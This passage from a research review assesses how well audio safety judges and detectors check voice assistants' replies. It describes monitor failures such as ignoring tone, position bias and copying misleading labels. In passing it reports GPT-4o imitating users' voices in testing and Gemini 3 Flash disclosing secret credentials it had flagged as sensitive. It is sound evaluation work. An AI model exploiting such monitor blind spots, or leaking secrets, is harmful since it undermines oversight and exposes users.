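The results with Whisper-Base are even harder to explain by lost trigger words. Whisper-Base made 2.7 times as many errors as Whisper-Large but reduced Llama's sensitivity no more than Whisper-Large did. In the analysis of the added models, MiniCPM's sensitivity from transcripts rose from −0.127 to 0.226 with Whisper-Large and 0.213 with Whisper-Base. Losing evidence of harm could not have caused that increase.

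Another possibility is that Whisper's transcripts changed how the judges scored every conversation. Sensitivity is a difference between two averages, so it falls if the judge rates safe conversations as less safe, even when it misses no additional harm. Differences in punctuation or in how the transcript divides turns could have this effect, and both sizes of Whisper might handle these similarly. Ivry and Watanabe note that an average error rate doesn't capture changes to turn structure.

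Llama's instructions changed as well. Cross-validation selected the basic instructions for reference transcripts, but for Whisper's it selected a version stating that a typical conversation should score about 0.75. The 38% is therefore not the effect of swapping the transcripts alone. The new instructions are unlikely to have caused the fall, though, because the procedure picked whichever instructions gave the highest sensitivity, so keeping the basic ones would probably not have improved the result with Whisper.

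The fall in the score is large enough to take seriously. To find the cause, a researcher could keep the instructions fixed and report the safe and unsafe averages separately. They could then correct only the decisive words in Whisper's transcripts, then only the punctuation and turn breaks, to see which correction restored the score.

Giving a judge the audio along with the transcript sometimes reduced the effect of transcription errors. With Whisper-Large transcripts, Gemini's specificity fell from 1 to 0.4 when it had only the text, but to 0.8 when it had both. Its sensitivity fell to 0.015 either way. Qwen2.5-Omni with both inputs became more sensitive as the transcripts got worse, from 0.090 with the reference transcript to 0.143 with Whisper-Base. A developer can't assume that the recogniser with the fewest errors will suit every judge, and needs to test the combination of recogniser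 and judge that the product will use.

### Removing the words but keeping the melody

An audio judge may score a conversation differently from a text judge because it picked up something in the tone or because it recognised the words differently. To separate these explanations, Ivry and Watanabe cut the recordings into 160-millisecond pieces and reversed each piece in place. This keeps the original length and roughly the same rise and fall, but makes the speech sounds run backwards.

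Earlier research suggests that reversing speech in 160-millisecond pieces makes most of the words unintelligible. According to *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), listeners understand more than 90% of speech when the reversed pieces are shorter than 50 milliseconds, but less than 25% when they are longer than 100. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) found a similar pattern in speech recognisers, whose performance fell rapidly beyond about 50 milliseconds and levelled off after 100. A judge might still make out an occasional word.

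Ivry and Watanabe estimated how much tone affected each judge's two measures, first with clear speech and then with the scrambled version:

| Judge | Measure | Effect in clear speech | Effect in scrambled speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 | Sensitivity | −0.055 | −0.088 |
| MERaLiON-2 | Specificity | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sensitivity | 0.005 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Specificity | −0.087 | −0.076 |
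| Audio Flamingo 3 | Sensitivity | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Specificity | −0.015 | −0.015 |

Llama served as a check because its score can't depend on tone, and the same comparison showed an effect of exactly zero. The effects on sensitivity for Qwen2-Audio and Flamingo were too small to distinguish from zero. The other four effects remained after scrambling, so they probably came from something other than the words.

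Whatever the judges picked up beyond the words may not have helped them. All four clear effects are negative. If the figures are changes in sensitivity and specificity, as the labels suggest, tone made the judges slightly worse at noticing harm or at ranking it. Scrambled speech also sounds strange, so a judge could be reacting to the distortion. The control is reasonable evidence that these models respond to sound beyond the words, but not that doing so improves their verdicts.

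### The harms began as text

The benchmark's most important limit is that GPT-4o, as instructed, wrote every harm into the text of a turn. The severity scale is also mostly about content, such as implicit threats at level 3 and explicit violence at level 5. A text judge with the reference transcript therefore has nearly all the information that determined the right answer, and the audio can confirm that information but rarely correct it.

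The synthesiser may have further weakened the contribution of tone. It copied the speaker's voice from the original harmless turn, so a threat could have had some of that turn's calm delivery. Ivry and Watanabe acknowledge that synthetic speech is cleaner and more regular than real speech, and that the recordings contain few of the interruptions, background sounds and recording faults of real conversations.

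Some of the lines seem to depend on delivery. In *Trustworthy Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a talk about this research, Ivry (2026) gave the examples "Just do it now. Trust me," in a hushed, pressing voice, and "Go ahead. See what happens," in a low, clipped one. But the benchmark does not pair each of these lines with a friendly reading of the same words, so a text judge can get full credit by flagging the phrase every time.

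The conversations also differ from those a voice assistant has, because two synthetic speakers discuss subjects such as cars or cooking, and either may say the unsafe line. The results are still a useful guide to what current judges can do when the harm is in the words, but they can't show whether hearing the audio helps when the words are harmless.

Speech made from written requests can be easy for an audio judge to classify. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a safety judge for text, images, video and audio, in versions with three billion and seven billion parameters. Both versions scored an F1 of 100% at recognising harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of written instructions presented partly as audio in this test. On MuTox's recordings of real people, they scored only 42.2% and 45.4%, even though their training data included clips from the same collection.

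Zhu and colleagues argue that transcribing a recording discards useful signs such as hostility and urgency. They may be right, but they didn't test a text judge on transcripts of the audio sets, so we can't tell from their scores whether hearing the recordings helped. MuTox may also be hard for every kind of judge, because many of its clips are short and ambiguous.

### A comparison on real recordings

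The strongest evidence in favour of audio comes from TikTok. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed to moderate videos and live streams. In one experiment, the model received either a transcript or the sound, along with the same background information about each post. The test sets contained about 45,500 posts for sexual violations and 117,400 for violent ones, in more than 100 languages, and at least three people had labelled each post.

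The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks violations above harmless posts. Random ranking would score about 0.12 on the sexual set and 0.08 on the violent one, because those are the shares of posts that break the rules.

| Input and training | Sexual violations | Violent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, with the underlying model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
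| Audio, with the whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

When the whole model was trained, the audio version did clearly better than the transcript version on sexual violations, and their 95% intervals don't overlap (0.509 to 0.599 for audio, 0.402 to 0.495 for transcripts). This is plausible, because sexual sounds and a suggestive delivery can be obvious in a recording even when the transcript is harmless. The gain for violence was much smaller and could be chance, since those intervals overlap widely.

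On sexual violations, replacing the transcript with audio raised the score by 0.041, and training the whole model added another 0.066, more than half of the total gain. Ye and colleagues report only one transcript baseline and don't say whether it was trained as thoroughly. A fully trained text judge might have closed part of the gap.

They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of hearing tone and other sounds from the harm done by transcription errors. The posts were in more than 100 languages, so many of the transcripts could have been poor. An audio model might then do better just by recovering words the transcripts got wrong, which would matter less for an assistant with a clear synthetic voice.

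A second experiment suggests that training is an important reason audio judges differ. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of their model with the same total budget. The first was trained mainly on transcription, the second more on recognising sounds and answering questions about recordings. The first transcribed more accurately, with an error rate of 20.3% on a multilingual test compared with 29.9% for the second, but it was worse at moderation. It scored 0.459 on sexual violations and 0.517 on violent ones, compared with 0.565 and 0.580 for the second.

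So the version that concentrated on transcription scored about as low on sexual violations as the transcript baseline, even though it had the audio. A developer who chose an audio judge by its word error rate would have picked the one that was worse at catching these violations.

### Why hearing may add so little

One explanation is that many audio-language models effectively transcribe the speech internally and then reason about the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested this by comparing such models with chains in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to the same underlying language model. Comparing Llama with Qwen2-Audio is harder to interpret because both the model and its input differ. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching chain, but Qwen2-Audio did not.

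The models still carried information about tone in their internal representations but did not use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* attributes this to what developers train the models to do, which is consistent with Ye and colleagues' second experiment. The chains did better in background noise, so taking in sound directly did not guarantee robustness. *LALM-as-a-Judge* reaches a compatible conclusion, that text can dominate safety judges' verdicts even when they have the audio.

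Newer systems may make more use of sound. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measured how much assistants' decisions changed when they received a recording instead of its transcript. In 206 test conditions with an audible cue, the decisions of a pipeline that passed only the words to its language model changed by 0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Decisions changed more in eleven systems that take in audio directly, and ten of those also changed more than two versions of the pipeline with different language models. When the pipeline also passed on labels for emotion and background sounds, the change in its decisions rose to 0.06.

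These were assistants deciding how to act, and a model can recognise a risk but still respond unsafely. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash identified spoken English requests involving credentials such as account numbers as sensitive 98.0% of the time, but disclosed the secret in 88.8% of its answers to the same requests. An assistant that ignores an audible cue might therefore still notice it when acting as a judge.

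In one VoxSafeBench task, models judge recordings that contain an unsafe sound. A speaker says something harmless, such as an explanation of physics, over sexual moaning, and the model decides whether the recording is suitable for its purpose. A judge that read only the speaker's words would probably pass these clips. The eight audio-language models that Wang and colleagues tested caught between 27.0% and 66.3% of the unsafe clips, and Gemini 3 Pro caught the most. When Wang and colleagues instead described the background sound in writing, the best of three text models caught all of them.

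## Do audio judges use the tone they hear?

An audio judge receives a reply's tone along with its words but can still reach a verdict from the words alone. The words are often enough to answer a question about a recording, so a model can do well in training without learning to rely on tone. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, call this shortcut learning: relying on the simplest cue that gives the answer. They cite studies in which audio-language models kept much of their score after researchers removed the audio, or followed the words when the voice contradicted them. Ivry and Watanabe's scrambled recordings suggest that judges do react to sound beyond the words, but this reaction can make a verdict either better or worse.

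Ordinary tests seldom reveal whether a judge is ignoring tone, because angry speakers tend to use angry words. The same-words test can reveal this by pairing recordings that differ in tone but not in wording. If the two recordings in each pair call for opposite answers, a judge that decides from the words alone scores 50%, the same as guessing.

### Same words, two emotions

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used this principle to build a test they call a counterfactual audit. They took 189 sentences that people might say to an assistant and had a synthesiser speak each one in two different tones, such as angry and sad, or surprised and neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a suitable reply to each version without naming the emotion. To give an invented example, if a user said "My sister is moving back home", the reply to the surprised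 version would share the surprise, and the reply to the sad version would offer comfort.

The researchers tested 11 audio judges in two ways. In pointwise judging, the judge received one recording of the user and chose the better of the two replies. In pairwise judging, it received both recordings and matched each to a reply. Guessing gives 50% either way. The researchers also repeated each test with a cue, an instruction to consider only the tone of voice and not the words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the judges:

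| Judge | One recording | One recording, with cue | Both recordings | Both recordings, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2 | 65.3 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 | 60.1 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 58.7 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.1 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Voxtral Small | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.0 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 54.1 |

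Gemini 3 Pro could clearly tell the two recordings apart, but with only one of them and no cue it scored 55.2% (95% interval 50.1% to 60.1%), little better than guessing. Most judges from other developers stayed near 50% even with both recordings. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro did a little better, at just under 60%, when it had one recording and the cue. The pairwise results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less certain because they cover only about half of the 189 items.

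A judge should do somewhat better with two recordings than with one because it has more information. Under the standard statistical model of telling two noisy signals apart, an unbiased judge that is right 65.3% of the time with one recording would be right about 71% of the time with two. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.0%, so the extra information explains only a small part of the gap between 65.3% and 91.0%.

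A general preference for one of the replies could explain more of the difference. If a judge prefers the comforting reply whatever the user's tone, it picks that reply for both recordings and gets one of them wrong. In pairwise judging it has to use both replies, so the preference no longer determines its answer. Miller and colleagues argue that they ruled this out because another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the paired replies similar quality ratings. However, the median pair differed by one point out of five on both relevance and naturalness, which could be enough to sway a judge that gives tone little weight.

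The result doesn't seem to depend on the speech being synthetic. Each model's pattern of successes and failures stayed much the same with recordings of people saying the same sentences.

A harder version of the audit used 500 pairs of longer conversations. In one pair, a cheerful user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, and the assistant finds none. The user moves on to other requests and eventually asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms, and the assistant answers vaguely. Both versions have the same words, but the user sounds frazzled from the failed restaurant search onwards in the first and only at the very end in the second. The right reply apologises for not finding a restaurant in the first version and for the vague answer in the second.

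When given one conversation at a time, none of the 11 judges got more than 54.5% of these right, even with a cue to look for the change in mood. Gemini 3 Flash reached 79.4% with both conversations and the cue, but 53.0% with only one conversation. Judges did better in an earlier version of the test, where the user's last turn was enough to find the answer. In that version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with one conversation and the cue. An audio judge may therefore be more useful for a single exchange than for harm that develops over a whole conversation, such as growing emotional dependence.

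### Passing the parts and failing the whole

A wrong answer doesn't show what the judge failed to do. It may not have recognised the emotion, or it may have recognised it but not known which reply was suitable. Miller and colleagues therefore tested each step separately on the same items. To test hearing, they gave the judge the recording and the names of two emotions, and asked which one fitted. To test its choice of reply, they gave it a transcript labelled with the correct emotion, and no audio. They then compared the results with the full task, in which the judge had to do both from one recording. These are the percentages correct, all with the cue:

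| Judge | Recognising the emotion | Choosing a reply when told the emotion | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5 | 96.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 94.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2 | 96.6 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 92.6 | 53.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.3 | 80.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.4 | 84.7 | 47.1 |

GPT-4o could respond appropriately to an angry or sad user but often couldn't tell the two emotions apart in the audio. The Gemini models recognised the emotion much more often but frequently failed to use it. Gemini 3 Pro passed separate tests of recognising the emotion and responding to it, yet still chose the wrong reply in the full task, on 19% of the items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 26%. Miller and colleagues call this a Potemkin failure because the model only appears to understand.

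Gemini 3 Pro failed the full task on 26% of the items where it passed both parts. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, the rate was 51%, which is what guessing would produce. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the hearing test has only two options. A model that can't recognise an emotion will still guess its name correctly half the time, and may then guess again in the full task.

Overall accuracy is a fairer measure. If Gemini 3 Pro had always acted on the emotion it named, and chosen replies as well as it did from labelled transcripts, it would have been right about 75% of the time instead of 65.3%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 78% instead of 60.1%. Even after allowing for lucky guesses, then, both models lose accuracy when they don't act on the emotion they name, which is a reason to consider judges that identify the tone in one step and assess the reply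 in another.

In the longer conversations, Gemini 3 Pro identified the user's emotion correctly in 88.9% of turns when told to expect a change. But even with a transcript that labelled every emotion correctly, it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o only 52.3%. The models had trouble working out what had upset the user, so better emotion recognition alone would not fix the problem.

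The judge's task in this audit is also easier than in a safety check. Even in pointwise judging, the judge can rely on one of the two replies being right. A safety judge usually has to decide whether a single reply is acceptable, with nothing to compare it to.

### Comparing the delivery itself

The counterfactual audit concerns the user's tone. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can compare how two people speak, which is closer to judging an assistant's delivery. The benchmark contains 5,175 pairs of recordings from existing collections of human speech. The judge receives an instruction, such as to whisper, speak quickly or stress a certain word, and decides which recording follows it better. The judge can also declare a tie, except on questions about speed.

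The five judges averaged 47% across the five criteria (style, speed, emphasis, age and gender), 32 percentage points below the human average of 79.2%. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 17.7 points below people. It nearly matched them on speed (88.9% compared with 91.0%) and did slightly better on the speaker's age, which people also found difficult. Six raters provided the human figures by judging 250 of the pairs.

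Most of the trouble came from ties. The table separates pairs with a real difference from pairs where both recordings followed the instruction or neither did:

| Rater | Style, real difference | Style, tie | Emphasis, real difference | Emphasis, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 18.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 69.0% | 3.8% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
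| SpeechJudge | 63.4% | 1.7% | 63.0% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o Audio almost always picked a winner, even when neither reply was better. This matters for safety because in most pairs of replies from a well-behaved assistant, both will be acceptable in tone. If the judge still rates one as colder or more hostile, a developer might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. A developer might also miss a real problem when both replies are menacing, because the judge would still pick one as better.

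SpeechJudge did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically to compare how natural speech sounds. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this skill doesn't transfer to judging particular qualities of delivery. Developers therefore can't assume that an existing speech-quality judge will detect a change in delivery.

Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs that shared a transcript with pairs that didn't. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when the words matched and 36.6% when they differed, while people scored about 86% and 85%. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on wording when they judge style. But ties probably explain some of the drop, because the reported accuracies are possible only if ties were more common among the pairs with different words. If all the style ties were in that group, Gemini would have been right on about 74% of the rest of that group, a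 much smaller drop. On emphasis, Gemini scored lower when the words matched (43.5%) than when they differed (56.4%). These models seem to have trouble hearing which word someone stressed, even when nothing else changes.

### Which tasks and prompts worked

Some of these weaknesses respond to better instructions. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, tried several ways of presenting recordings to GPT-4o-Audio. They used pairwise judging because they had found it consistently more reliable than pointwise judging. The best design on average joined the two recordings into one continuous clip, with a signal between them, and preceded it with four solved examples that were also joined. The percentages correct were:

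| Task | Basic prompt | Joined clips and four examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two pronunciations of a word match? | 46.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| In which of two recordings does the same person speak faster? | 46.9 | 55.3 | 77.8 |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 |
| Which English clip sounds more natural? | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Which Mandarin clip has better quality? | 70.5 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
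| Which Thai clip has better pronunciation? | 65.5 | 64.0 | 77.5 |

GPT-4o-Audio was already reasonable at judging sound quality, and the new design brought it close to human performance in judging the pronunciation of single words. Joining the clips, without any examples, raised pronunciation accuracy to 66.0%, which was nearly all of the gain. The model still had difficulty judging speaking rate, which people found fairly easy. Adding a transcript mostly didn't help, which makes sense for tasks that don't depend on the words.

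The advice to join clips does not hold for every judge. Jeon and colleagues tried it and saw no substantial difference. Park and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one recording of a speaker and two more recordings, and asked which of the two came from the same person. It was right 88% of the time when they joined the recordings with a tone between them. With separate files, it chose the same position every time, so its accuracy was 50%. When the task was to tell a clean clip from a noisy one, joining the clips lowered the share of answers based purely on position from 20% to 5% for Gemini, but raised it from 61% to 97% for GPT-Audio.

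### When the test itself supplies an answer

Park and colleagues are mainly concerned that the prompt can let a judge appear accurate without using the audio. They tested six audio judges, and for each common way of using them, they changed something that shouldn't affect a judge that relies on the audio.

To make up for judges' weak hearing, some developers give them a written description of the recording, with details such as "mean pitch is high" and an emotion label from a separate classifier. Park and colleagues gave six judges both a recording and such a description, but replaced the classifier's label with a wrong one. Five of the judges then identified the emotion correctly in at most 10% of cases, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight emotions. The sixth, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 38%, compared with 68% from the recording alone.

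The judges copied wrong labels mainly when they couldn't check them by listening. When the label named the wrong spoken language, the four judges that could recognise languages well from sound were still right at least 97% of the time. But a developer would be most tempted to provide a label when the judge can't check it. If a detector wrongly labels a menacing reply "neutral", an audio judge may repeat the error, and its agreement with the detector would not be independent confirmation.

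The position of a misleading label in the prompt also mattered. Park and colleagues again supplied the recording and put a wrong emotion in different parts of the prompt. GPT-Audio repeated the wrong emotion 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. A safety prompt could have the same effect if it told the judge that the replies came from an assistant with a warm, friendly voice.

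In the pairwise test, Park and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in every trial of all four tasks. Audio Flamingo 3 did the same when comparing clean and noisy speech, but it correctly distinguished angry from neutral speech 95% of the time. Developers can therefore learn little about how a judge handles one quality by testing it on another. They also need to swap the order of the recordings, because a judge that always chooses the first one would get a perfect score if the right answer always came first.

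Even capable judges tend to choose by the order of the recordings when the difference between them is small. Gemini 3 Flash picked the clean clip over the noisy one 98% of the time, but it agreed with people only 69% of the time on pairs of synthetic voices they had rated at least a point apart for naturalness. Swapping the order changed its preferred recording in 42% of those pairs. Manakul and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-Audio's position bias grew as recordings became closer in quality. Position bias is likely to affect judgments of subtle differences in an assistant's manner too.

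### Why the same judges can rank systems well

Other studies report much better agreement with people. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025), Chiang, Wang and colleagues had people and two audio judges assess how well four speech models followed instructions about speaking style and played roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. This is strong evidence that an audio judge can assess style when given a clear description of what the user asked for. However, people may not agree much about something as subjective as style, so matching their level of agreement may be a low standard.

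*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to compare five voice assistants on 1,001 spoken requests in Chinese and English. Some requests named a tone of voice, and others left the assistant to infer a suitable one. For each request, the judge compared an assistant's reply with one from a fixed baseline assistant and was not told which would come first. It also received the text of the request and the tone or other vocal quality being tested. The researchers then had people compare 416 pairs of replies and ranked the assistants from their choices.

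The human and automatic rankings of the five assistants were identical in English, a correlation of 1.00. In Chinese the correlation was 0.90, because one pair of neighbours swapped places. Only five of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.90 or higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the assistants were also easy to tell apart. In Chinese, for example, the judge's overall scores ranged from 14.3 for the weakest to 70.8 for the strongest.

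In *Audio Judge*, GPT-4o-Audio could barely tell in which of two recordings the same person spoke faster, but with joined clips and examples, its ranking of systems on spoken chatbot answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. Those human preferences concerned the content of the answers, so this result depended little on tone. On a second benchmark, which also covered accent, emotion and sound effects, Manakul and colleagues combined the votes of three Gemini 2.5 Flash judges, which separately assessed the words, the manner of speaking and the sound quality. The resulting ranking of 13 systems had a correlation of 0.91 with the human one.

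A judge could produce these results and still have poor accuracy on single replies, because errors can cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose one assistant gives the better reply to each of 200 requests, and a judge picks that reply only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge will prefer the better assistant overall more than 99% of the time, even though it gets about 80 of the 200 pairs wrong.

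A safety check often depends on those individual verdicts. Suppose ten of 1,000 replies have a harmful delivery, and a judge is right 65% of the time about both harmful and harmless replies. On average, it would catch six or seven of the ten but also flag nearly 350 harmless ones. Repeating the test on the same recording may not help much. When Park and colleagues ran their emotion and language tests five times and took the majority answer, accuracy never changed by more than 0.8 percentage points, because the judges were making the same mistakes each time.

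Averaging also fails when a judge's errors favour one system. Manakul and colleagues found that every judge they tested preferred the longer of two equally good answers. They argue that this didn't distort their rankings because no system benefited consistently, but it could distort a comparison between two versions of an assistant if the new one talks more. A developer can still reasonably use an audio judge to check whether a new version generally sounds colder than the old one, if the difference is large and people have confirmed the judge's preferences on a sample. Even then, the judge may be unfit to decide whether to block a particular reply.

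### From suitable style to harmful delivery

All these tests concern style, emotion, voice quality or how well a reply suits the user. None measures whether an assistant's delivery made harmless words unsafe. In the counterfactual audit, the two candidate replies have different wording, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the judge could hear the user's sadness and choose suitable words, not that it could tell a kind reading of those words from a sneering one.

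SpeechParaling-Bench comes closer, because its target qualities include cold, sarcastic, contemptuous, rude and "evil" tones. But its requests specify the tone, so the judge can listen for it and should count a convincing sneer as a success. A safety judge has to notice a sneer that nobody asked for and then decide whether the policy forbids it. The audit results give reason to doubt that a judge would do this, because several judges recognised an emotion when asked about it directly but ignored it when making a different decision.

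Liu and colleagues' method could provide much of the material for a direct test. In one of their tasks, an assistant repeats a given sentence in a specified tone. Researchers could collect contemptuous and polite readings of the same harmless sentences, remove the tone instruction, and place each reading in a conversation where an assistant might say it. People would first decide which readings broke a written safety policy. An audio judge would then assess each recording separately, with no hint that tone was being tested.

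## Can separate sound detectors do better than one audio judge?

An audio judge has to make out the words, notice who is speaking and how, and pick up any other sounds, all while applying a safety policy to what it hears. Miller and colleagues found that Gemini models often failed to act on emotions they could recognise. They suggest that a judge whose answers depend heavily on the prompt may still be useful as part of a larger pipeline.

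A developer can build a pipeline with a separate tool for each job. One tool checks the voice, another detects sounds such as gunfire, and a text judge reads the transcript. A fixed rule or a language model then combines the results.

### Checking for one approved voice

The simplest detector only checks whether the assistant is still speaking in its assigned voice. OpenAI built one for GPT-4o in 2024, after the model occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing. OpenAI had already trained the model on examples in a few preset voices, made with voice actors. The detector compared the voice in each reply with the chosen preset while the model was generating the audio, and blocked the reply if they didn't match.

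OpenAI tested the detector on speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. In English, it caught every meaningful change of voice (a recall of 1.0), and 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). In other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision was 0.95, though OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more of these conversations than necessary.

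Precision depends on how common the problem is, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of its test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half of them did, the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal conversations. If a wrong voice appeared in only one in 10,000 real conversations, a detector with that error rate would interrupt more than 400 normal conversations for every one with a wrong voice. The published figures are therefore better evidence that the detector catches imitations than that it rarely interrupts normal conversations.

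A separate detector is unusually well suited to checking that a model speaks only in its approved voice. The developer knows that voice in advance, so the detector only has to notice a departure from it, without identifying the other voice. Any departure breaks the rule, whatever the words are. But the detector would pass a threat spoken in the approved voice.

### How AudioGuard combines sound and words

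AudioGuard, the safety filter that Kang and colleagues described in April 2026, applies the same idea to many voices and sounds. It processes each recording in two ways, which can be done at the same time.

SoundGuard works directly on the audio. A pretrained network built to tell speakers apart converts the recording into a set of numbers, and a small classifier converts these into scores between 0 and 1. Each score indicates how strongly the recording matches one label, such as gunfire, a child's voice or a particular celebrity's voice. Kang and colleagues trained the classifier on sound effects, speech mixed with sound effects, and speech in known voices.

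ContentGuard checks the words in a recording. Whisper large-v3 transcribes the recording, and a text judge scores the transcript for risks such as fraud or sexual content. The judge is based on Google's small Gemma 3 model, and Kang and colleagues trained it partly on imperfect transcripts.

A list of rules then turns the scores into a decision. Write s for a sound score, c for a content score and τ for the threshold that a score must reach:

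rule r fires if s(k) ≥ τ(k) for every sound label k in the rule, and c(l) ≥ τ(l) for every content label l in the rule

Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. These invented scores are for two recordings of the same words:

| Label | Child's voice | Adult's voice | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
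| Does the rule fire? | Yes | No | |

AudioGuard can distinguish between these recordings, which a text judge could not do. A rule can also use only one kind of score, for example to block any scream or any instructions for fraud. Each rule leads to an action, such as allowing the recording, blocking it or sending it to a person for review, and the rules have an order of priority. A developer can change the rules without retraining either detector, and can see which scores caused a block.

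This simple rule can miss harmful recordings. If a third recording scored 0.48 for a child's voice and 0.99 for sexual content, the rule would not flag it, because a very high score on one label can't make up for a score just below the threshold on the other. Errors also accumulate. If each detector recognises its part of the harm 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a rule that needs both will catch only 81% of cases.

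### How the test recordings were made

To test AudioGuard, Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench, which contains 13,535 English recordings. They collected sound effects from public libraries, cloned the voices of public figures from samples, and used language models to write lines that people might say on podcasts, in meetings or in voice chats. They then synthesised these lines in the chosen voices. They also extended part of the collection to 16 more languages, using Google Translate and further speech synthesis.

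The English speech includes 4,275 unsafe recordings and the same number of harmless ones that are hard to classify, such as news reports with alarming words. Three people checked the labels, and Kang and colleagues kept only the recordings on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a real filter would have to handle.

They also discarded unsafe recordings that an ordinary transcript filter had flagged, so the scores don't measure how much AudioGuard would improve a check on ordinary replies.

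### How large is AudioGuard's advantage?

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with five audio-language models, which they prompted to act as safety judges. Their main results count an answer as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right. For recordings without speech, only the sound label counts. They also published separate results for the sound labels alone. The table shows both sets for AudioGuard and for Gemini 3, the best of the prompted judges on average:

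| Test | Gemini 3, main result | AudioGuard, main result | Gemini 3, sound only | AudioGuard, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-content combinations | 0.357 | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.832 |
| Non-speech sounds | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.573 | 0.875 |
| Recordings from a commercial voice generator | 0.732 | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.790 |

The largest gap is on voice-content combinations, where Gemini 3 mostly failed to identify the voice. Almost none of the gap comes from judging the words. When Kang and colleagues scored only the content labels on these recordings, Gemini 3 was right 93.4% of the time and AudioGuard's text judge 93.6%.

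The voice-identification task may have understated how well some general judges recognize voices. The prompt asked for the celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", and a program accepted only exact matches, so a variant of the correct name could have been marked wrong. Some models may also have declined to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, and it correctly refused 98% of such requests in testing. If GPT-Audio, one of the judges in the comparison, had similar training, some of its low score of 0.289 could reflect a privacy safeguard rather than an inability to recognize voices.

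The results for non-speech sounds are even harder to interpret. By definition, the main result and the sound-only result should be identical on this test. AudioGuard's are almost the same, although the paper's text gives its sound-only accuracy as 0.815, not 0.875. Gemini 3's differ by 0.176, so AudioGuard's lead could be about 13 points or about 30. The published prompt also has the judges report only the speaker and the content category, and doesn't mention gunfire, screams or other sounds. Kang and colleagues don't explain how they scored answers that had no place for a sound label.

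The scores for recordings from the commercial voice generator have a similar problem. AudioGuard scores 0.890 for getting both labels right but only 0.790 for getting the sound label right, which is impossible because any answer with both labels right also has the sound label right. If 0.790 is correct, AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 on this test by at most six points instead of 16. These inconsistencies don't reverse any of the comparisons in the table, but they make the size of the gains uncertain.

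Training gave AudioGuard another advantage. Kang and colleagues trained it on their own categories, using the same kinds of cloned voices and sound effects as in the test, while the other judges had only a prompt. AudioGuard led Gemini 3 by an average of 25 points on the three tests from AudioSafetyBench. Its average lead was four points on four tests that other researchers had built, though those tests depend less on voices and sound effects.

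The comparison therefore doesn't show whether separating the jobs helped, or just training on the right examples. Kang and colleagues argue that training one model for everything would require costly recordings labelled for both sound and content, and that the model would adapt poorly to products with different rules. Both objections are plausible, but the researchers did not train such a model for comparison.

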